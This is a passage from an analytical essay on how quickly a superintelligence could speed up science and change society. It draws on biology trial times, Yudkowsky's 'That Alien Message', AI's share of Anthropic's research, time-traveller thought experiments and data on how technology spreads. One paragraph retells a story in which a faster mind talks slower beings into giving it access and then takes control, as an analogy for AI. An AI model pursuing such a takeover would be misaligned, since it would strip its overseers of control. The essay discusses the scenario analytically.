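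Cells, animals and machines operate at fixed speeds, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their ideas. Chaotic systems are nearly as hard for a superintelligence to predict as for anyone else. Laws, habits and governments slow change, and an AI that respected people would not just override them. Nothing can travel faster than light. Amodei expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of these limits, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells, but not around physical laws.

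With these limits in mind, he estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

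The CRISPR case supports him less than it seems to. In hindsight, we can see which of the thousands of odd facts known in the 1980s would matter, but a biologist at the time would have had to investigate a great many of them, and most would have led nowhere. A million tireless biologists could do that, but they would need a lot of laboratory space.

Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. This makes sense if each experiment in a series has to wait for the one before it, while many series can run at once. Suppose a new treatment needs ten rounds of experiments and each takes six months. The treatment would take at least five years, but other teams could finish a thousand others in the same time.

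Some of Amodei's own examples are hard to fit into even ten years. He suggests that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. Nobody could show in that time that a drug lets people live to 150, because even the oldest volunteers would have to survive for decades first. Amodei recognizes this and hopes for reliable biological signs of ageing that researchers could measure sooner, but they would still have to find out whether changing those signs makes people live longer.

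MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the objection about experiments. First, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing and designing the most useful experiments. Second, they could have abilities that no human scientist has, such as expert knowledge of every field at once. Third, overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could happen even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced far enough.

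The reply about averages preserves the calculation but changes what it describes. If mathematics and theoretical economics advanced by several centuries while builders and doctors worked much as before, the average might still be a century of progress, but Times Square would look almost the same.

### How much evidence a better mind needs

Kelly assumes a superintelligence would need about as many experiments as we do. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) challenges this with a story about a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 changes.

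The people of Earth work out that the message is a kind of picture, a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives. By comparing the two, they begin to infer the physical laws of the senders' world. The senders eventually turn out to be slow and rather stupid. The people of Earth persuade them to provide an internet connection, then order materials from the senders' laboratories and take control, all within three of the senders' days. The senders are meant to represent us, and the people of Earth an AI we have built.

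Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. One yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but at that rate twenty observations could pick out one possibility in a million. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

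*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply by a computational physicist, calls this passage wrong or at least misleading. One difficulty is that the effects are too small to see. For an apple falling near the Earth's surface, corrections from Einstein's theory are about one part in a billion, while a webcam picture a thousand pixels high shows the apple's position to about one part in a thousand. No mind, however clever, could tell from the three frames whether Einstein's theory or Newton's was right. Yudkowsky makes only the more believable claim that the mind would think of Einstein's theory, not that it would know the theory was true.

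A drug trial is meant to settle that second question. Suppose a disease kills 10 per cent of patients within a year and a drug reduces this to 8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group, with and without the drug, followed for a year. If the drug reduces deaths to 1 per cent, about 100 patients in each group are enough. A mind that designed much better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials. Amodei makes this point when he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. But even the smaller trial takes a year, because some of the deaths the drug might prevent would not happen until late in the year.

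Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved only those few days. Most of the remaining months went on making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. Amodei thinks that approval could have come after about two months, but that large gain would have come from running the trials and the approval process differently.

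A superintelligence might be confident that a drug was safe long before a trial could end, because it could compare the drug with every similar molecule and with millions of medical records. Yudkowsky's argument is strong here, since old data probably contain far more than we have found. But patients and regulators would still have to decide whether to trust the conclusion, and if they couldn't follow the reasoning, they would reasonably ask for a trial.

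Software is much closer to what Yudkowsky describes. A programmer can run a new program at once, and a good set of tests takes minutes. The AI company's own research is slower than most programming because testing a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks.

A mind that needed less evidence could save a lot of time here. Suppose a company has 64 possible designs for its next model, knows that exactly one is best, and needs a week to test each. Testing them one after another takes 64 weeks. If the researchers could devise week-long tests that each ruled out half of the remaining designs, they would need only six weeks, because halving 64 six times leaves one. This would be more than ten times as fast. Six tests is also the minimum if all the designs are equally likely to be best at the start, so an even smarter mind could do better only by knowing beforehand which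 designs to ignore. Whether such efficient tests exist depends on the problem.

### The position in late 2026

AI should therefore speed up AI research before other fields. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

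These findings are consistent with each other. If the steps of a research project follow one another and Claude's 26 per cent took no time, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the project would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, half of the work would have to take no time, and to go ten times as fast, nine tenths of it would. The actual speedup could be higher than 1.35 times if Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower because Claude's share does take time, much of it spent waiting for computers.

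Forethought proposes that governments and companies agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI systems automating half of machine-learning researchers' work. Claude's 26 per cent does not necessarily mean that AI is halfway to that threshold, because leading work under supervision is different from replacing the people who do it.

Ord would also have the leading companies report their generation times, especially for training new models. If a company still needs six months to train and test a model once AI does nearly all the research, it can progress ten times as fast only if each new model brings as much improvement as ten successive models do now.

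## A modern person sent back to the Stone Age

The people in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade already had mines, railways and factories to turn new ideas into products. To see how much a person could do with knowledge but without that industry, we can reverse the Times Square thought experiment and send a present-day New Yorker back twenty thousand years to the visitor's band, with nothing but what he remembers. If superior knowledge were enough to transform a world, he could do it there.

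Tim Urban poses a similar question in Wait But Why's *How Useful Would Your Current Knowledge Be*. A walker passes through a time warp and finds himself naked in 10,000 BC, where a peaceful tribe takes him in. How could he use his knowledge to improve their lives and his own? Urban's assumption that the tribe would welcome him is generous, since a lone stranger might not have lived long enough to teach anyone anything.

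In *The end of the world challenge* (Simply Statistics, 2014), a statistician set himself much the same test. He thought he could propose Newton's laws, write down the basics of calculus and discover the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend to follow a bell curve. He probably couldn't build an internal combustion engine, because he knew the concept but too few of the details. Foragers would have had little use for anything on his list.

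The programmer Walter Bright (2009), in *One Million Years B.C.*, considered the obvious inventions to give a band of 20,000 years ago and rejected most of them. Nomads would have to carry clay tablets that held a few sentences each. A cart built without saws or nails would be heavy and fragile, and there were no roads. He settled on iron because it is useful to everybody, though he doubted that many of us could find, recognise and smelt the ore. He thought potters' skills would be enough to build a furnace, but an open pottery fire seldom gets much above 900 °C. Smelting iron takes about 1,200 °C, which requires charcoal and bellows. People in China were making pots about 20,000 years ago, yet nobody smelted iron on a large scale until little more than 3,000 years ago.

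### Twain's Yankee and Anderson's sergeant

Novelists have imagined the journey in more detail. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, the head superintendent of an arms factory, is knocked out and wakes up in the year 528. He says he can make guns, boilers, engines or anything else. He escapes burning at the stake by claiming to have caused an eclipse whose date he happens to know, and King Arthur makes him the second most powerful person at court. Armourers then make him a lightning rod and some wires, which he uses to blow up the wizard Merlin's tower. Four years later he has secret factories, schools and a telephone line, and his trained men have grown from a dozen to a thousand. He boasts of what a despot could do "with the resources of a kingdom at his command".

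The boast is accurate, because Hank takes over royal mines, a tax system and skilled metalworkers instead of building anything from scratch. Twain also helps him by dressing the knights in plate armour, which real smiths did not make until about eight centuries after the story is set.

The traveller in Poul Anderson's *The Man Who Came Early* (1956) has no kingdom. The blog Poul Anderson Appreciation (2014) reads the story as a reply to L. Sprague de Camp's novel *Lest Darkness Fall*, whose hero thrives in sixth-century Rome after borrowing money from a banker and setting up a brandy still. In Anderson's story, lightning throws Gerald Roberts, an American sergeant who has been training as an engineer, from 1950s Reykjavik onto an Icelandic beach shortly before the year 1000. He is better off than Urban's walker because he has a pistol and a box of matches, and he speaks modern Icelandic,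 which the farmers can follow.

Gerald offers to work as a smith, ruins two spearheads and sets the smithy on fire. He suggests a cannon, but he can't say how to mix the powder or cast the barrel, and the farm doesn't have that much iron. "You haven't the tools to make the tools to make the tools," he says. His host Ospak sees merit in his plan for a ship with a deep keel and a triangular sail, but such a ship couldn't land on a beach or go up a shallow river, and the sail would make a poor tent. Then a neighbour's son attacks Gerald with a sword, and Gerald shoots him. He has no relatives to pay compensation or fight for him, and he doesn't know that the law requires him to announce the killing at the first farm he reaches. His silence makes him an outlaw, and the dead man's family hunt him down.

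Authors decide how their stories end, so neither book is evidence of what would happen. The books are more useful as lists of what a traveller needs. Some of Gerald's failures came from ignorance. He couldn't supply saltpetre for gunpowder, but it forms in old dung heaps, and Ospak kept cattle. He knew that certain stones point north but not where to find one, though a smith can weakly magnetise an iron bar by hammering it while it lies along the Earth's magnetic field, as William Gilbert reported in 1600. He could easily have announced the killing if he had known to. But even a perfect memory would not have given him a smith's manual skill, more iron, deeper harbours or a family.

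### An electric generator from nothing

The principle of a generator is simple. A magnet turning near a coil of wire drives a current through the wire. Suppose the traveller is an electrical engineer and the whole band wants to help him. His simple design uses 100 metres of copper wire, one millimetre thick, wound into 250 square turns with ten-centimetre sides. A lodestone, a naturally magnetic lump of iron ore, will spin inside the coil.

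| Part | Materials | Tools | Skills | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | Dry wood, turf | Stone axes | Keeping a fire short of air without putting it out | Woodcutters, and someone to watch the heap at night |
| Copper | Green copper ore, clay | Furnace, crucible, skin bellows | Recognising ore; judging 1,100 °C by the colour of the glow | Prospectors, diggers, a team for the bellows |
| Wire | 700 g of copper | Hammerstones, flint blades, flat stones for rolling | Reheating the metal before it cracks; joining short lengths | A smith and a helper |
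| Insulation | Plant fibre, beeswax | Spindle, pot | Covering the wire without gaps | Several spinners |
| Magnet | Lodestone | Something to shape it with | Telling it from other dark stones | Travellers or traders |
| Frame and crank | Hardwood, hide, fat | Stone adze and drill | Making a shaft that turns evenly | A carpenter |
| Meals | Game, fish, plants | Spears, nets, baskets | Knowing the country | Everyone else |

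The engineer would need only a few kilograms of rich ore and perhaps a few hundred kilograms of wood. Skill would be harder to acquire, because he has read about most of these crafts but practised none of them, and the band can't teach him metalwork. He would probably crack several crucibles before he made any copper. The band also moves camp when food runs short, and it can't take the mine or the furnace along.

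The wire would come out in short pieces. If each is half a metre long, he needs 199 joints, and a single bad one breaks the circuit. Even if he gets 99 joints in 100 right, there is about a 13 per cent chance that they all work, so he would spend a long time looking for the fault.

Suppose he finds it. The highest voltage the machine can give is

voltage = 2π × *f* × *N* × *A* × *B*

where *f* is the number of rotations per second, *N* the number of turns in the coil, *A* the area of each turn and *B* the strength of the magnetic field. A good lodestone might give a field of 0.01 tesla, about 200 times the Earth's. At five rotations a second, the result is 0.8 volts. The wire's own resistance then limits the useful power to about 0.04 watts, and even a weak phone charger supplies more than a hundred times as much.

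He would have nothing useful to connect to it anyway. A light bulb needs glass and a vacuum pump. He could build an early kind of telegraph, which moves a magnetised splinter at the far end of a long wire, but everyone he might want to signal lives close enough to hear him shout.

His knowledge would still save him a great deal of time. People first smelted copper about 7,000 years ago, and Michael Faraday built the first generator in 1831. The engineer could skip nearly all the wrong turns in between because he knows that a generator is possible and roughly how it works. With a copper deposit nearby and a patient band, he might build one in a few years. Making copies large enough to be useful would require a settled village that grew enough food to feed its smiths.

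### A toaster and a pencil

Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried something similar in modern Britain. He took the idea from a Douglas Adams novel in which a man stranded on a primitive planet finds that he can't build a toaster. Thwaites bought a toaster for £3.94 and took it apart. The Independent's *How to make a toaster* reports that he counted 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. He told Marketplace (2011) that the count was so high because he opened the components and included the pieces inside them.

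His own version had 27 parts and five materials, according to GOOD's *The Handmade Toaster*. He went to the Forest of Dean for iron, to the mountains of western Scotland for mica, and to Anglesey for acidic water containing dissolved copper. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* says he planned to use only the kinds of tool people had before the industrial revolution. He broke this rule. The Victoria and Albert Museum's *The Toaster Project* lists a furnace built from hair dryers and a chimney pot, and he smelted some of the iron in a microwave oven.

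Thwaites spent nine months and £1,187.54 on his toaster, about 300 times the shop price. In Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, he called the result a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the original. When he plugged it in, the heating element melted after about five seconds. A trained metallurgist would have done better, but Thwaites could travel by train, buy lunch and ask experts for advice, which the engineer among the foragers could not.

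*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) claims that nobody on Earth knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar comes from California and Oregon, and the graphite from Ceylon. The factory mixes the graphite with clay from Mississippi and bakes it at about 1,000 °C. The eraser contains rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. Read also counts the people who made the loggers' saws, the lighthouse keepers who guided the ships, and the men who poured concrete for the dam that powers the sawmill. Each knows a tiny part of the process. Read, who campaigned for free markets, concludes that no "master mind" could direct them all.

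A superintelligence might be an exception to the claim about knowledge, since it could learn at least as much of each trade in the chain as people can put into words or show on film. It would still need people or robots to cut the cedar. Read's argument also applies only to factory-made pencils. In sixteenth-century England, people wrote with sticks of local graphite wrapped in string, and a burnt twig leaves a mark on bark. The traveller would do better to look for substitutes like these than to copy what he had at home.

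### Knowledge that needs little equipment

In *Wasted Journey*, Tom Faber suggests sending the Stone Age something concrete and practical instead of a gadget. Several of the most valuable ideas in medicine and farming need little equipment.

Boiling water kills the microbes that cause most diarrhoea, and a band without pots could boil it by dropping hot stones into a container of hide or bark. Washing hands takes water and a little wood ash. Both habits are hard to promote because people don't notice the illnesses they avoid. In the 1950s the anthropologist Edward Wellin described a health campaign in Los Molinos, a Peruvian town of about 200 households. In two years, a health worker persuaded 11 households to start boiling their water. Many residents thought boiled water was for the sick. Foragers would have had less to gain than these townspeople, because a small band that moves often is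 less likely to contaminate its own stream.

Inoculation against smallpox means scratching material from a patient's sores into a healthy person's skin, which usually causes a mild case and then protects the person. It would probably have been useless in 10,000 BC, because smallpox spreads only from person to person and could not have survived among small, scattered bands. Even where the disease was common, people resisted inoculation. The minister Cotton Mather had learned of the practice from Onesimus, an enslaved African man, and the doctor Zabdiel Boylston tried it on about 240 people during an epidemic in Boston in 1721. Roughly 2 per cent of them died, compared with 14 per cent of those who caught smallpox in the ordinary way. Most of the town's doctors opposed Boylston, and somebody threw a bomb through Mather's window.

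Crop selection may be the most useful thing to teach a band that lives near wild wheat. Ripe wild wheat drops its seeds on the ground, but a few mutant plants keep them on the stalk, and a farmer who replants only those seeds soon has a field that is easy to harvest. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in 1990 that early farmers could have changed the whole crop within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 or 30. Archaeologists have since found that the change took 2,000 years or more, so a visitor who knew which ears to save could greatly shorten the process. But the band would have to settle down and save its best seed even when food ran short in spring, for its grandchildren's benefit.

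Bright is probably right that writing would do little for nomads, but it can spread very fast among people who have a use for it. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, knew that white Americans could store speech on paper, and by 1821 he had invented a set of characters for his own language. Some of his neighbours suspected witchcraft, but he and his young daughter convinced them by each reading out messages that the other had written down out of earshot. Thousands of Cherokee learned the system within a few years. Sequoyah had advantages over a stranger from the future. He belonged to the community, anyone could see within minutes that his invention worked, and paper was for sale.

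### Semmelweis and the doctors of Vienna

The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had most of those advantages too. In the 1840s he worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which trained medical students in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. Figures in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* show that from 1839 to 1847 about 90 of every 1,000 women died in the students' clinic and 34 in the midwives'. In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a scalpel cut his hand during an autopsy. According to the Science History Institute's *Ignaz Semmelweis*, the damage to Kolletschka's organs looked the same as in women who died of childbed fever.

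Semmelweis concluded that students and doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. That May he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime, a cheap bleach. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, the death rate in the students' clinic fell from 11.4 per cent in 1846 to 1.3 per cent in 1848.

Handwashing was an easy idea to adopt. It needed only a basin and some bleach, it worked within weeks, and the hospital's own records showed the effect. But any doctor who accepted it also had to accept that he had probably killed some of his patients. According to ScienceAlert, senior staff also saw the grime on their hands as a sign of hard work and thought airing the rooms was enough. *The Short Unhappy Life of Ignaz Semmelweis* reports that higher authorities stopped a commission that was to investigate whether deaths followed autopsies.

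Semmelweis made things worse for himself. The New York Review of Books notes that he left it to friends to publicise his results instead of writing them up, and the James Lind Library describes him as dogmatic and intolerant. He also couldn't say what the "something" was, because nobody had yet shown that microbes cause disease. Doubts about his theory were reasonable, but they were a poor reason not to try the bleach.

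Some of the handwashing in Vienna probably continued after the hospital let Semmelweis go in 1849, although the popular version of the story says it stopped. From 1848 to 1859, 36 of every 1,000 women died in the students' clinic and 31 in the midwives' clinic. The difference between the clinics had fallen from 56 per 1,000 to 5. The same records show that the high death rate began with an advance in medicine. About 12 women in 1,000 died before the hospital's doctors routinely performed autopsies, and 53 in 1,000 died in the first ten years after they started.

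### Factories, laboratories and people for hire

A superintelligence would arrive in Times Square, so the naked traveller is a poor model for it. Hank Morgan, who had a kingdom to work with, is a better one. In New York, the engineer could buy wire, bearings and modern magnets and finish his generator in an afternoon. With a magnetic field thirty times as strong, the same coil at the same speed would give 24 volts instead of 0.8. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so he would get about 30 watts, enough for several bright lamps. An AI system with no hands could order the same parts and pay someone to assemble them.

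The people in Read's pencil supply chain work for wages, not because they want a pencil, and some may never have seen one. A buyer with money doesn't have to convince them that pencils are a good idea, whereas Gerald had to convince Ospak about the keel. Firms already make circuit boards, machined parts and strands of DNA to order for customers they never meet, so a superintelligence could have much of a new machine made by people who didn't know what it was for.

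Factories can quickly make only what they are equipped to make. The most advanced machines for printing computer chips contain more than 100,000 parts, and their mirrors come from a single company, which had to develop new ways of polishing and measuring them. If a superintelligence designed a better machine tomorrow, its suppliers might need new equipment to make the parts, and other firms might need new equipment to make that equipment. Gerald complained of the same problem, though a superintelligence would start with far better tools. Every stage would also need testing, which takes time however good the design is.

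Some of the necessary skill isn't written down anywhere. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of them managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A superintelligence could question such people or watch them through a camera, and it might need fewer attempts than a human beginner. But nobody would yet have the skill to build a new kind of machine, so someone would have to learn it by trial and error.

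Money also can't buy every kind of consent. It can pay for a new drug, but regulators have to approve the drug and patients have to agree to take it. A power station needs land that belongs to someone, and neighbours can block it in court. Semmelweis could order his students to wash their hands while he held his post, but he had no authority over doctors in other cities.

Hank Morgan tries to avoid the problem by building in secret, but in the last part of the novel he faces it all at once. The Church pronounces an interdict, which closes the churches and stops religious burials. The railway and telephone workers desert, and the Church bans electric light. Hank's deputy, Clarence, is left with 52 people he can trust, all boys between 14 and 17, too young to have grown up with the old beliefs. They kill an army of knights with electric fences and machine guns, but are then trapped behind the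 corpses, which begin to make them ill.

American Heritage takes this ending as a sign that Twain privately doubted progress was automatic. Hank knew how to make nearly everything in his factories, but he could not run them without the workers. An AI system that rented its computers and paid its staff through a bank would also depend on other people, at least until it had machines that could do their work.

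## How long new technology takes to change a society

A superintelligence in New York could order parts from existing factories, but changing how those factories work would be harder because their owners have already paid for their current machines. Premise 4 of the Times Square argument is that a superior mind's ideas would become physical change without long delay. Nobody can observe this yet, but economic historians have measured the delay for many human inventions. The electric motor is their best-known case.

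### Electric motors in American factories

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 might well have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison had been selling electric power since 1882, yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half of that power.

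In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. In a typical factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if most of the machines were idle, and when a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

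Manufacturers at first used electricity to turn their existing shafts. In 1895 a professor visiting a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, found two motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill now got its power from a dam upriver, but the shafts and belts upstairs had not changed. Other factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In the last step, called unit drive, every machine got its own motor.

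Unit drive saved some energy, but David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the large gains to the changes it allowed in factory design and layout. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings. Machines could be arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant in a line instead of back and forth. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

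| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Motors' share of factory power grew more in the first two decades in the table than in the third, but productivity grew much less. Output per hour rose by 28 per cent from 1899 to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the following ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879 and began to rise only in the 1920s.

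Factory owners could have had sound financial reasons to wait so long. Suppose an old mill costs $10 per unit of cloth to run. A new electric mill costs only $7 to run, but building it adds $5 per unit over its lifetime, for a total of $12. An owner who already has an old mill keeps it, because $10 is less than $12. A newcomer has to build a mill, and if the old type also costs $5 per unit to build, he chooses electricity at $12 over the old type at $15. The new design therefore spreads as fast as old mills wear out and new firms appear. If cheaper power then cuts the electric mill's running cost from $7 to $4, its total cost falls to $9, and even the owner of an old mill should rebuild.

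David and Wright report that old plants in the United States were still serviceable, so replacing them did not pay. Electricity then became much cheaper in real terms between 1914 and 1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings. The war, and later the law, also ended mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70 per cent faster than prices within a decade, so employers had more reason to save labour and to train the workers they had. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation of the surge in productivity. By Devine's count, 45 years passed between the first electric motor in a factory and electricity's 78 per cent share in 1929, but the change might have come sooner if power had been cheaper or labour more expensive in 1900.

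### Measured lags across countries

The United States was one of the leaders in electricity. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured how long technologies take to reach the rest of the world, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years and the median at 35.

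Comin and Hobijn estimated when a technology arrived in each country from how its use grew there, rather than by looking for the first telephone or lorry. In their model, use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more gently later, so a curve that is still steep points to a late arrival. For steam and motor ships in merchant fleets, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. In nearly a third of the cases with enough data, the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and they left those cases out.

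They also found that newer technologies spread faster. A technology invented ten years after another had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries caught up with one another three times as fast in using technologies developed since 1925 as in using older ones.

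In 2026, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found an average lag of 41 years. They also estimated how much developing countries use a technology once they have it, compared with rich countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Use in developing countries (rich countries = 100) |
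|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in the average country has shortened a great deal, but not at a constant rate. If lags had kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade from the internet's six years, they would have reached zero for technologies invented in about 1997, but the 3G networks of 2001 took seven years.

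The bottom two rows also make adoption look faster than it was, because they count everyone within reach of a mobile signal, whether or not they own a phone. A 4G network is also an upgrade to an existing system, and the operator can often put the new equipment on the old masts. Solar power took longer than the telephone, as it was expensive for decades and had to compete with power stations that still worked.

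The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype and get a lag of 37 years. But electric cars were on American streets in the 1890s, and counting from then would make the lag well over a century. Similarly, AI is a slow technology if the count starts at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, but one of the fastest ever if it starts at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Another possible starting date is 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented.

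### Four fast changes

Some societies have changed a great deal in far less than 45 years. Averages hide these cases, which matter most to someone who expects AI to change the world quickly. The end dates in this table are a matter of judgement, since none of these changes stopped on a particular day.

| Case | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiji Japan | 1868, new government | 1905, victory over Russia | 37 years |
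| South Korea | 1962, first five-year plan | 1996, entry into the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 34 years |
| American war production | December 1941, entry into the war | 1944, peak output of aircraft | about 2½ years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020, publication of the virus's genome | December 2021, first dose for more than half the world | just under 2 years |

Japan's new rulers, who had taken power in the name of the emperor Meiji, feared that the Western powers would colonise the country if it stayed weak. In 1871 they abolished the feudal domains and sent about half of the leading ministers abroad for almost two years to see how other countries worked. They hired thousands of foreign engineers and teachers at high salaries, then replaced them with Japanese graduates. In 1872 the country's first railway opened and the government announced compulsory schooling. Japan had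 bought most of the navy that destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905, including the flagship, which was built in the north of England.

Incomes changed much more slowly than the navy did. According to Comin and Hobijn, Japanese output per person rose from 42 per cent of the average for today's industrialised countries in 1870 to 56 per cent in 1920, closing about a quarter of the gap. Japan drew level with Britain in output per person around 1980.

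South Korea went further in less time. Output per person in the four fast-growing economies of Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore rose by about 6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1995, or nearly eightfold in all. Comin and Hobijn found that these places had often lagged behind sub-Saharan Africa in adopting technologies invented before 1950, but adopted later ones about as quickly as the rich countries did. The Korean government steered cheap loans to firms that managed to export, and the firms bought their technology abroad. Japanese engineers helped to build the steelworks at Pohang, which started production in 1973, and Hyundai's first car of its own, in 1975, had a Mitsubishi engine and an Italian body design.

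Economists disagree about how much of the East Asian growth came from using resources better, but the two estimates that Comin and Hobijn quote for Korea are close, at 1.5 and 1.7 per cent a year. Most of the rest came from more machines, more schooling and more people at work. A country has to save for the machines, and a child needs a dozen years to finish school, which helps explain why even this very fast change took a generation.

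American industry switched to war production within months. The last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February 1942, and the same companies were soon making tanks, guns and aircraft engines. The country built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. Factory owners switched because the government paid for much of the new plant, promised to buy everything they made, and banned their old products. The switch was also easier because many machines by then had their own electric motors, so workers could move them without rebuilding the shafts.

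Even so, the most ambitious plant took about three years to reach its target of one bomber an hour. Ford began work on the factory, at Willow Run near Detroit, in the spring of 1941 and met the target in 1944. The factory had so much trouble with tooling and staff that people called it "Will It Run". Another company had already designed the bomber, which first flew in 1939.

The Covid vaccines are the only case in the table that includes an invention. They were developed quickly mainly for organisational reasons. Governments paid for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that usually follow one another, and the virus was so common that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. Vaccination then spread quickly because health services could use their existing clinics, and nurses could give the new injection much as they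 gave any other. By the end of 2021 about 58 per cent of the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries the figure was under 10 per cent.

The choice of start date makes the lag look shorter in this case too. Two of the most widely used vaccines contain messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Researchers had used messenger RNA to get mice to make proteins by 1990, thirty years before the first product based on the method was approved. If Comin and Hobijn had counted from 1990, the vaccine's lag would look less unusual.

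### Copying and inventing

Like the pilot from the New Guinea Highlands, Japan and South Korea copied technology that others had invented. South Korea's growth per person has fallen to between 2 and 3 per cent a year since it caught up, which suggests that growth is slower once there is nobody left to copy.

But premise 4 concerns what happens after somebody has had the idea. If a superintelligence did the inventing, everyone else would be like a country catching up by learning from a far more advanced one. South Korea is a fairly good comparison, and it shows that a society that tries hard can adopt a century of other people's technology in about 35 years. That is much faster than the original inventors managed, but much slower than the decade Forethought imagines.

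The comparison with Korea could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the speed of change. The Koreans adopted machines whose faults other people had already found and repaired, whereas a superintelligence's first design for a new kind of factory would have no working example anywhere. But Korea had to pay foreign experts by the hour, and a superintelligence could give every firm its own adviser at once. Such advisers might matter more than any single invention, and the main recent dispute about how fast AI will spread centres on them.

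### Normal technology and its critics

In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They describe three stages. A method is invented, then it is developed into a product, and then people start using the product and organisations change to suit it. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the last stage. David's factories are one of their examples.

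They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One American company sold hospitals a program that warned of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The company's own figures looked good, but when outside researchers tested the program at one hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. After such an experience, a hospital has good reason to test the next program for a long time, even if its makers say it is very clever.

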